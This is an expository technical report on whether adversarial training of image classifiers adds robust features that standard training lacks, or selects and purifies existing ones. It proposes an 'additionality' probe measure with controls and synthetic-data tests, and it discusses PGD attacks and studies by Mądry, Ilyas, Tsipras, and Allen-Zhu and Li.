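# Does adversarial training learn robust features that standard training does not, and how can one measure it?

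## Adversarial training and the dispute over its features

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter the network's answer. Instead of using the original training examples, as in standard training, engineers use altered copies, and they keep recomputing the alterations during training to increase the network's current error as much as possible. The resulting robust network resists attacks that almost always defeat a standard network. It tends to classify ordinary inputs somewhat less accurately, but pictures of what drives its decisions make more sense to people.

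Researchers broadly agree on these effects but disagree about what happens inside the network to produce them. A classifier computes many intermediate quantities, called features, from an image and combines them into a decision. Adversarial training might make the network rely on a more robust subset of the features that standard training would also find. It might remove a fragile part from each feature. Or it might produce features that standard training never finds. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, as does the vocabulary of the dispute.

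### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a classifier now gets wrong. The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

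Attackers find such changes with the same tool that engineers use for training. Training holds the data fixed and moves the network's weights θ so that the loss L falls. An attack holds the weights fixed and moves the input x so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and, after each one, pulls the result back into the set S of allowed changes:

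$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here y is the correct label and Π is the pulling-back step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) largely established PGD as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They took five images from each of two datasets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and found that the runs ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is experimental, and a PGD score is only an upper bound on robustness, since a stronger attack may find a change that PGD missed. More recent evaluations mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

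The same paper gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the engineer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the altered images, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. The network's robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. When they trained against the one-step attack at a large limit, the network overfitted to the narrow set of changes that attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Anyone comparing the features of adversarially trained and standard networks should therefore first check that the adversarially trained network is robust.

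That check requires both clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under attack within the perturbation limit. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained modest residual networks on CIFAR-10 with standard and adversarial training, using a separate adversarially trained network for each perturbation limit.

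| Limit (ℓ∞) | Standard network, clean | Standard network, attacked | Robust network, clean | Robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Robust networks have improved a lot since those figures were published. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the public RobustBench catalogue reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust networks now lose less clean accuracy than they used to, but the CIFAR-10 models at that limit are still on average about 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than standard networks of the same architecture, or of a similar one for roughly half of them. Only two models in the whole catalogue have higher clean accuracy than their matched standard network,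 each by less than half a point.

The network may well lose accuracy because adversarial training throws useful features away. But it could also lose accuracy because cleaning a feature removes something that helped on ordinary images, or because new features take up capacity that the old ones needed. We need a definition of a feature to distinguish these explanations, since the two accuracies are not enough.

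### Useful and robustly useful features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

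$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Δ is the set of allowed changes. Ilyas and colleagues attach thresholds, ρ and γ, to the two inequalities to distinguish more useful features from less useful ones. A useful but non-robust feature satisfies the first inequality but not the second, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. In this framework, a classifier consists of a set of features, a weight for each, and a constant, and it outputs the sign of the weighted sum plus the constant. For a deep network, the features are the activations in the last layer before the output.

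Under these definitions, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and on Δ, so a feature that is robust at 2/255 may be non-robust at 8/255. The definitions also don't involve a network, so a robust feature exists, as a function of the image, whether or not any network computes it. Showing that a dataset contains robust features therefore does not show that a standard network has learned them.

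Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can count as useful and non-robust even when everything predictive in it is robust. Suppose that a feature f is the sum of a robustly useful feature and a fragile one that carries no information about the label. If an attacker can move the fragile part far enough, f meets the definition. They argue that their experiments rule this out as an explanation of their results, because networks trained on labels that matched only the adversarial changes still did well on ordinary test images. Much of the dispute is about whether it can be ruled out for real networks in general.

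### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues built a model simple enough to work through by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. For example, d could be 10,000 and η could be 0.03.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation falls to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

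Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.06. This is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1, but the attacker can shift all of them against the label at once, which moves their means from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side, and its accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and its accuracy stays at 95%.

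By these definitions, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The average of the weak features, rescaled to unit variance, has a usefulness of about 0.95, which falls to about −0.95 under attack. Standard training therefore rewards relying on the average, while adversarial training penalizes it.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this data model, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ when the attacker can shift inputs by 2η. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. This bound is specific to the invented data and need not hold elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues describe a closely related task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one.

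Both classifiers in the example take a weighted sum of the same 10,001 numbers and differ only in the weights. Tsipras and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier sets the weights on the weak features to zero. (Their full theorem, which also covers the standard classifier, needs a mean of at least 0.04 with 10,000 weak features, slightly more than the 0.03 used here.) A standard classifier can use the strong feature and still be fragile. The best possible one combines it with the average of the weak features and reaches about 99.95% accuracy on clean data, but falls below 1% under attack because the weak features outweigh the strong one.

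They found much the same with linear classifiers on real images. To tell handwritten fives from sevens, the standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the few best-correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

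But a linear model could hardly have produced a different result. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, point out that such models do not train their features, so adversarial training can change only the weights on them. A deep network also learns its features, and the accounts disagree about how adversarial training affects them.

### Selection, purification, addition

On the selection account, a deep network behaves much like the worked example. Standard training already produces the robust features, alongside many fragile ones, and adversarial training shifts weight from the fragile to the robust. This is the natural reading of Ilyas and colleagues, who write about robustness in terms of excluding features. They describe adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning a useful but non-robust combination of features, argue that robustness can come from removing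 features from a dataset, and suggest viewing adversarial training as a prior over which features a network learns. However, they do not claim that a standard network contains every feature a robust one uses. Their framework lets each classifier learn its own set of features and does not require the robust set to be a subset of the standard one. They also allow that adversarial examples may have causes other than non-robust features. Selection is best treated as an interpretation of their work, which they could give up without changing much else in their account.

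Allen-Zhu and Li write that in adversarial training, a network will "neither learn new, robust features nor remove existing, non-robust features". Instead, they argue, it mostly purifies a small part of each feature that standard training has already learned. In their explanation, gradient descent leaves a faint trace of the average of the training data in every neuron. An ordinary image barely activates this trace, but an attacker can perturb an image in its direction, and adversarial training removes it. They prove this for two-layer networks on synthetic data.

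For real networks, they compare each neuron's weight vector after standard training with its weight vector after adversarial training. They expect a high cosine between the two, such as 0.8, for most neurons, and a cosine of at most about 0.2 between a trained neuron and its own random starting point. They report that AlexNet and ResNet-34 fit this pattern on CIFAR-10. This evidence calls for caution because the adversarial run started from the standard network's weights, which by itself favours a close match. A cosine of 0.8 also leaves 36% of the vector's squared length in other directions, which is a lot to call "a small part". Although they state the principle firmly, their surrounding claims are modest. They describe the fragile traces as "one of the causes" of adversarial examples and treat the cosine as a provisional measure.

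Addition is the claim that the robust network has features which the standard network lacks. Its usual source is the abstract of Tsipras and colleagues, who attribute the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy to robust classifiers "learning fundamentally different feature representations than standard classifiers". On its strongest reading, this phrase asserts addition. But their introduction says only that the features *can* be fundamentally different, and by the middle of the paper they say that the two kinds of model might *depend on* very different sets of features, which a defender of selection could accept. Their theorem concerns a linear model, where addition is impossible. The support for the strong reading is therefore the phrase in the abstract and pictures of what robust networks respond to, and the paper was probably not meant to defend that reading.

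*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) later gave a better argument for something like addition. Yuanzhi Li, one of its authors, also co-wrote the purification paper. The data consist of patches, a few of which carry a strong, robust feature of the class, while many carry a weak, non-robust one. In the paper's simulation, each input has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. Early in training, the network's weight on each kind of feature grows in proportion to the sum of the cubed strengths, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. It also grows with the square of the weight already acquired, so an early lead compounds. Soon the non-robust feature is enough to fit the training labels, the loss is close to zero, and the weight on the robust feature stops growing while it is still very small.

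Adversarial training stops the network from relying mainly on the non-robust feature. The attacker in the simulation has a limit of 1.2, enough to wipe out a patch of strength 1 but not one of strength 2. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack cancels it and its growth stalls, while the robust feature keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, this shift happens around the 150th pass through the data. Li and Li report the same tendency on three image datasets, although their theory covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack.

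The standard network in their analysis ends training with a tiny weight on the robust feature, so adversarial training does not quite add the feature either. The feature will seem missing from the standard network if one looks at what the network uses, but it may seem present if one looks at what can be extracted from the activations.

Robustness seems to require more network capacity, and both sides of the dispute can explain why. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that classify well after standard training predict the same class for every input after adversarial training. One would expect this if the network had extra features to learn. But Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the same observation supports purification, since in their theory a network needs the additional complexity to suppress faint signals.

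Recent work has not settled the question. Much of it starts from superposition, the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes superposition as a rival explanation of adversarial examples. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), robust networks drop more features than standard ones, which best fits the view that adversarial training selects features. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features, depending on task difficulty and network capacity.

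### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research examines a network's internals to work out what it computes, and this is especially informative for robust networks. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient for each pixel of an image, which measures how strongly that pixel affects the loss. The plots look like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks they trace edges and other parts of the image that a person would consider relevant. Tsipras and colleagues also attacked both kinds of network with a far larger perturbation limit than the one used in adversarial training. The altered images often looked like members of another class for robust networks, but like noisy versions of the originals for standard networks. The researchers call the gradient experiments exploratory.

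How much a robust network's legible features reveal about a standard network depends on which account of adversarial training is right. If adversarial training selects features, the legible ones are present in standard networks too, and a good enough tool should find them there. Ilyas and colleagues warn, though, that an explanation showing only those features will misdescribe a network that also relies on fragile ones. If adversarial training purifies features, a robust network is something like a cleaned copy of the standard one, and a researcher can study the copy to learn what the original neurons respond to. If it adds features, the legible ones may belong to the robust network alone, and studying them would reveal little about the standard one.

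## What counts as an additional feature

To test whether adversarial training adds features, a researcher must first define what it means for a standard network to lack one. A network can lack a feature in several senses, and an experiment that detects one kind of absence can easily miss another.

### What "never learns it" can mean

Suppose a unit in a robust network responds to the outline of a frog, and researchers look for the same feature in a standard network. They start from the standard network's representation, which is the vector of its activations at a given layer. They then fit a readout without changing the network. The readout is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts the frog feature from the activations. Most papers call it a probe.

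The feature may be absent from the representation, meaning that some images with different values of the feature produce identical activations and no function of the activations could tell them apart. Networks do lose information as it passes through them. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each convolutional layer's own input a linear function can reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of their nine image classifiers, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters span several pixels. But larger, non-linear decoders kept recovering more wherever a layer compressed its input, so the researchers treat such figures as lower bounds. Absence is similarly hard to prove, because a better readout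 might succeed where another failed.

The feature may also be present in a form that the readout cannot extract. For example, two activations u and v might each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the feature might be their product. No linear readout of u and v predicts the feature better than a constant guess, but multiplying them gives it exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats low probe accuracy as a sign that either the information is missing or the probe is too weak.

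A readout may succeed even though the network doesn't use the feature. According to the review, a representation can hold information that later layers never access, such as leftovers from earlier processing. The standard network in Li and Li's theory is close to this case, since it ends training with a tiny weight on the robust feature. Finally, the standard network may compute something that matches the feature on ordinary images but goes wrong under attack, as one would expect on the purification account.

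These last two possibilities are easy to overlook when a readout scores well. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear readout to a robot-control model to predict how much of a task remained. Its R² was 0.95, meaning that it predicted 95% of the variance. When they changed the object named in the instruction, so that the robot's progress no longer counted towards the task, the readout's output hardly changed. It had probably relied on the camera images alone. A second readout, trained at a later layer on altered instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on the original data was only 0.33. Shifting the activations in the direction that the first readout associated with progress did not make the robot's actions more like those of a later stage. So a signal can be easy to decode without depending on the right inputs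 or affecting what the model does.

Standard training may learn some robust features and later lose them. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that a network's shallow layers become robust early in standard training, then lose that robustness as training continues. The paper is part of research on natural image corruptions, so the pattern may not hold for deliberate attacks. If it does, comparing an adversarially trained network with only the final standard network would make some of these lost features look new.

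Tsipras and colleagues claim that the features of the best possible standard and robust classifiers can differ even with infinite data. This claim concerns which features each training objective rewards. A real standard network is not optimal, and its activations may well contain features that an optimal one would not use.

### Additionality and what it is relative to

A feature can be missing in one of these senses and present in another, so a useful measure needs explicit terms of comparison. This report measures additionality, a term from programme evaluation and environmental credit markets, where an activity is additional if it would not have happened without the intervention. The term is not established in research on adversarial training.

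Let f be a feature of the robust network, φ(x) the representation of a baseline network at a chosen layer, H a family of readouts, and P a distribution of inputs. The additionality of f is the share of its variance that the best readout in H fails to predict:

$$A(f) = \min_{h \in H} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[(f(x) - h(\varphi(x)))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x \sim P}(f(x))} = 1 - R^2$$

A value of 0 means the readout reproduces the feature exactly, and a value of 1 means it does no better than predicting the feature's average for every input. In practice, researchers fit the readout on one set of inputs and measure its error on another, so the value can exceed 1. A feature counts as additional if its additionality exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses beforehand.

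Whether a feature counts as additional depends on the baseline network, the layer, the readout family and the input distribution. For instance, a feature can be additional relative to the last layer of a standard network and still be easy to recover from a middle layer. Testing the claim that standard training never finds the feature therefore requires searching every layer, though the last layer is enough if the claim is only that the standard classifier has no direct access to it.

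Additionality does not show whether the standard network uses a feature. Establishing that requires intervening on the activations. It also does not show whether the unpredicted part of f helps classify images. That part could be noise, and residual and conditional probes can test for this.

### Why the readout must be limited

If the readout were unrestricted, almost no feature would count as additional. Suppose the standard network's activations still determine the input image. A powerful enough readout could then reconstruct the image, run a copy of the robust network on it, and return any robust feature without error. Additionality would be zero for every feature, even though the readout, rather than the standard network, had computed the robust features.

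Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that the problem begins well short of this extreme. They trained readouts on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to label words by part of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of readout to predict those labels, which is possible only by memorising words. A linear readout was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy on the real labels by a tenth of a point, to 97.3%, and on the random labels by more than twenty points, to 92.8%. Even the linear readout memorised a good deal, so a score isn't trustworthy just because the readout is linear.

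Researchers try to show that a network implements a particular algorithm by swapping parts of its internal state between inputs and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm's would. This requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map may be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that the network solves the task. It guarantees only that a map exists, but finding one from limited data might be impossible. In their experiments, though, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on a language task even with randomly initialised models that could not do the task.

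A linear readout is the natural default because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. As *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains, this means the next layer can directly access a linearly encoded feature. The argument for richer readouts is that linear ones can miss real structure. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts this and proposes a criterion for choosing a principled non-linear family: the choice should remain stable when the activations are recoded by an affine map, such as a rotation, stretch or shift. Linear readouts with a constant term meet this criterion, but matching networks neuron by neuron does not.

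Researchers have not agreed on how flexible a readout should be, so it makes sense to report results for several readout sizes. Spiridonov and colleagues did this when they compared trained layers with random ones. In 18 of 20 cases, switching from their linear decoder to their largest one changed the amount recovered but not whether the trained or the random layer did better. A difference between two networks is probably also safer to rely on than any single R² when measuring additionality.

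### Features that agree on the data and differ under attack

The choice of input distribution matters most when an attacker is involved. Suppose a standard feature s and a robust feature r each have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation on clean images is 0.98. The best linear prediction of r from s is then 0.98s, with an R² of 0.98², or about 0.96, and a typical error of about 0.2. Measured on clean images, r has an additionality of only 0.04, and most researchers would conclude that the standard network already has r.

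Suppose that an attack within the perturbation limit moves s by 3 and r by 0.2 in the same direction. The readout's prediction of r moves by 0.98 × 3 = 2.94, while r moves by only 0.2, so the two shifts differ by 2.74, nearly fourteen times the typical error on clean images. If the attack does this to every image, always guessing the average of r would be far more accurate than using the readout. So s and r are different functions, even though they agree on the data.

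In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from experiments on real images. They argue that a dataset does not uniquely determine features, because features depend on how a network processes the input to solve the task. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on the same images while computing different features.

A test of additionality should accordingly measure predictability twice, on clean inputs and on perturbed ones.

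| | r predictable on perturbed inputs | r not predictable on perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **r predictable on clean inputs** | The standard network already carries the feature in a robust form, as selection implies | The networks agree on the data but compute different functions, as purification implies |
| **r not predictable on clean inputs** | The attack itself is probably creating the correlation | The feature is additional on both kinds of input, as the strong form of addition implies |

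The table does not settle every case. If adversarial training built a new feature that tracked an old one on ordinary photographs, the result would look just like purification. Distinguishing these cases would require clean images on which the two features differ, and a standard test set may contain very few.

If one feature can be predicted from another only on perturbed inputs, the attack may have created the relationship. Suppose two unit-variance features are uncorrelated on clean images, and an attack moves both by +3 on a random half of the images and by −3 on the rest. A readout fitted to predict one feature from the other on the perturbed images would have an R² of 0.81, entirely because of the shared shift. The same readout would fail on a fresh attack that moved the two features in opposite directions.

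A readout fitted only on clean images may rely on a fragile combination of activations even when a more robust one is available. It is better to fit the readout on both clean and perturbed images, then test it with new attacks aimed at that readout.

### Fragile features that contain robust ones

A pair like s and r is easy to construct, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed with linear features. These have the form f(x) = a·x, where a is a vector of weights on the pixels, scaled so that f has variance one. Because f is linear, a change δ to the image changes the feature by a·δ, whatever the image was. The worst change within the limit ε therefore costs every image the same amount, and the feature's robust usefulness is

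$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon \|a\|_*$$

Here ‖a‖\* is the dual norm, which measures how far a change of size one can move the feature. For an ℓ2 attacker it is the Euclidean length of a, and for an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of the absolute weights. (Goh starts from unscaled weights, so his last term also divides by the feature's standard deviation.) The formula reproduces the earlier worked example, where an attack of size 0.06 lowered the usefulness of the weak features' average from about 0.95 to about −0.95. After scaling, the absolute weights in that average sum to about 32, so the attack lowers its usefulness by 0.06 × 32, or about 1.9.

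Goh applied the formula to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions of variation in the images as features. None of them was both useful and fragile, but he could construct such features in two ways. One was to add up many fragile features that were each nearly useless, as in the worked example. The other, which he calls containment, was to blend a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this second case.

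The features s and r fit this pattern. Any s with a correlation of 0.98 to r has the form

$$s = 0.98\,r + 0.199\,u$$

where u has variance one and is uncorrelated with r. If u also carries no information about the label, s is a case of containment. To move s by 3 while moving r by only 0.2, the attack has to move u by about 14 standard deviations. That sounds extreme, but by Goh's formula an ℓ2 attacker can do it whenever u follows a direction in which the images barely vary, with a standard deviation of about ε/14. The fragile part accounts for only 4% of the variance of s on clean images and for nearly all of its movement under attack.

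Measurements on clean and perturbed inputs can diverge for the same reason. If a linear readout predicts the feature a·x as b·x, its error is (a − b)·x, which is also a linear feature. On clean images, this error is small if the images vary little in the direction a − b. An attack can increase it by ε‖a − b‖\*, which does not depend on the images. Accurate prediction on clean data therefore does not limit how much an attacker can make the prediction and the feature disagree.

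Containment also shows why researchers should judge a whole representation rather than its individual neurons. Suppose the standard network has a second neuron equal to 0.98r − 0.199u. Each neuron is fragile, but u cancels when a readout adds them, leaving 1.96r. The readout therefore recovers r perfectly on both clean and perturbed images, so r is not additional. Crawford and colleagues cite *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) as evidence that real networks can build robust features by combining many useful non-robust ones.

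An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that containment does not explain all fragile features. They attacked each image so that a standard network would assign it to another class, chosen by a fixed rule, and relabelled the image with that class. If containment explained them all, the attack would alter the useless fragile parts, while the robust parts would still indicate the original class. A network trained on these images would then learn to associate each robust feature with the wrong label and would fail on ordinary test images. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the network classified 33.4% of the test images correctly, where chance is 10%. So some fragile features must carry real information about the label. Many others could still be cases of containment, since the result requires only enough informative ones to lift accuracy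 above chance.

Purification roughly means removing u from s. Allen-Zhu and Li would say that the standard network already had the feature and that adversarial training cleaned it. Someone who works with perturbed images could fairly say that the standard network never had r, but both would be describing the same two functions. Goh considered it an open problem to define robust features in a way that distinguishes containment from collections of weak but informative signals.

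### Controls

Two networks can differ for many reasons besides adversarial training, and the readout or a weak attack can make them seem alike. Any test for additional features therefore needs several comparisons beyond the main one.

Training a second standard network from a different random seed shows how much two runs of the same procedure differ. If a readout from the first standard network recovered 75% of the variance in the second's features and 73% of the variance in the robust network's features, adversarial training would have added almost nothing beyond the effect of changing the seed.

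A second robust network helps show whether a feature comes from adversarial training or is an accident of one run. A feature that adversarial training reliably adds should be recoverable from the other robust network but from neither standard one. To gauge how common accidents are, we can use results from Crawford and colleagues, who attacked a standard network and checked whether each successful attack also changed the average output of four networks trained identically from other seeds. At a limit of 3/255, about 40% of the attacks changed that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. When they compared an adversarially trained network with four others trained the same way, the share at 8/255 was about 37%, so robust networks also have peculiarities specific to one run.

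A comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture guards against the opposite mistake, crediting standard training with a feature it didn't produce. If a readout recovers a robust feature equally well from random weights and from the standard network, its success reflects the architecture and the readout. Researchers have found robust subnetworks inside untrained networks. A separate comparison is needed for each architecture, because Spiridonov and colleagues found that the difference between trained and random layers varied across architectures.

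The standard and robust networks should also share an architecture, a training set and data augmentation. Otherwise the robust network's extra features could come from its greater width or from images that the standard network was not trained on. Neither network should start from the other's trained weights, although the robust network did in Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison.

A single perturbation limit can give a misleading answer, so researchers should test a range. Crawford and colleagues used standard training on images altered to keep the features that a robust network relies on. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, which might suggest that robust features had largely carried over. Its accuracy fell to 9.3% at 5/255 and to 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They also estimated that the smallest ℓ∞ change that alters the features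 a network takes from the data averages about 3/255 for standard networks and 13/255 for robust ones. The features of both would probably be stable in a test well below 3/255 and unstable in one well above 13/255.

Finally, the attack must be strong and suited to the system being tested. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-examines a classifier that Yagoda and colleagues (2025) built on frozen features from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The classifier adds random noise to its input, which can mislead an attacker who relies on the gradient from a single run. Its reported robust accuracy was 46.0% under AutoAttack, but an attack that averaged over the noise reduced it to 17.3%. The first figure therefore overstated the robustness of the diffusion features.

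For additionality, an attack on the classifier's answer is not enough, because it may leave the feature and its prediction moving together. The attacker should search directly for the change that separates them most:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \left| f(x+\delta) - h(\varphi(x+\delta)) \right|$$

If the search is too weak, the readout will seem to predict the robust feature under attack when it does not, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the standard network already had the feature.

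## Testing on synthetic data with known features

When a readout fails to find a robust network's feature in a standard network, the feature may be missing or the readout may be too weak. With photographs, researchers have no independent way to tell which, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph. They can instead choose a few features, build every input from them, and train one network with standard training and another with adversarial training. They then know which features each network could have learned, so they can check whether a measure of additionality gives the right answer.

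The results depend on which features the researchers plant. With Allen-Zhu and Li's data, adversarial training only cleans features that standard training has already learned, but with Li and Li's data, it learns a robust feature that standard training neglects. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) planted robust but complex features, which their networks did not use after either kind of training.

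### Pure features and dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li generate each input as

$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi$$

The columns of the matrix **M** are the planted features M₁, …, M_d, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. The vector z holds the amount of each feature in the input, and ξ is noise. About k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k below √d, so each input contains only a few features. Researchers often use this model, called sparse coding, for images, text and speech. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w\* of similar size.

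The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron multiplies its weight vector by the input and outputs zero unless the result passes a threshold. At the start, a neuron's random weights may happen to line up slightly better with one planted feature than with the others, and training then pulls the neuron towards that feature. The network has somewhat more neurons than there are features, which is enough for every feature to get at least one neuron. After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants:

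$$w \approx \mathbf{M}_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'}\,\mathbf{M}_{j'}$$

The first term is a pure, robust feature. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, adds a tiny amount of every other feature.

The mixture builds up because gradient descent makes small, local improvements. Each step moves a neuron's weights in directions that agree with the label on average, over the inputs that activate the neuron. One such direction is the sum of all the features, weighted as in the label. It always agrees with the label, because the label is the sign of that sum, so every step adds a little of it to the neuron. Removing it would hardly lower the standard training loss, since an ordinary input contains few features and a direction spread over all of them barely affects the neuron's response. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the mixture accumulates even if the neurons start out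 as pure features.

To see why the mixture is fragile, suppose that d is 10,000, k is 28, each feature has one neuron, and every omitted constant is 1. Each feature in an image then has a strength of 1/√28, or about 0.19. The mixture has length 0.28, compared with 1 for the pure feature, and on an ordinary image it changes a neuron's input by only about 0.003. An attack that moves the image by 0.15 along the mixture changes a neuron's input by 0.15 × 0.28, or about 0.04. This is small next to 0.19, but the attack pushes all 28 active neurons against the label at once, for a total of about 1.2. The network's score on an ordinary image is usually below 1, so the attack reverses most decisions. If the neurons were pure, the same attack would shift the total by only about 0.04.

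For large d and k = d^0.36, which gives the 28 used above, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training produces a network that classifies nearly all ordinary inputs correctly and nearly all attacked inputs wrongly, even with unlimited training examples. Continuing from the same weights with adversarial training, using a one-step attack, produces a network that is almost always right, even against the worst ℓ2 attack of the same size. The total squared change in the weights during adversarial training, as a share of their total squared length, tends to zero as d grows.

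The mixture also points in the same direction regardless of the network's random starting weights, so an attack that works on one standard network will work on others, as attacks on real networks often do.

### What a readout would find

We can also use the example to check a readout. Let r be the output of a pure neuron in the robust network, and let s be the output of the matching neuron in the standard network, which still carries the mixture. If the threshold is half the strength of a feature and the readout predicts r from s alone, the additionality of r is about 0.001 on ordinary images and roughly 0.2 under the attack described above. Purification should produce this pattern, in which the readout is nearly perfect on clean data and noticeably worse under attack.

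But a researcher who fitted the readout to the weighted sums, before the threshold, would get an additionality of zero on both kinds of input. This result would not show what standard training had learned, because the layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions. Even random weights therefore preserve the whole input, and a linear readout could recover every planted feature from an untrained network too. The control with an untrained network would expose the problem.

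### Comparing weights in real networks

For real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li measure how similar two weight vectors are by the absolute value of their cosine:

$$\theta(w, w') = \frac{|\langle w, w' \rangle|}{\|w\|_2\,\|w'\|_2}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li expect θ, the cosine introduced earlier, to be about 0.8 or more between most neurons' standard and adversarial weights, and at most about 0.2 between either of these and the starting weights. They also expect it to be at most about 0.2 between most pairs of different neurons. Without these two upper limits, a high θ between standard and adversarial weights could simply mean that the weights had hardly moved from their starting values, or that all the neurons were alike.

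θ can be high even when robustness changes completely. In the example with 28 active features, a neuron's weights with and without the mixture have a θ of 0.96, yet only one of the two networks fails under attack. Allen-Zhu and Li report a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-34's weights stayed similar after adversarial training. Before adversarial training, the network had a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Afterwards, its clean accuracy was above 65% and its robust accuracy was above 42%.

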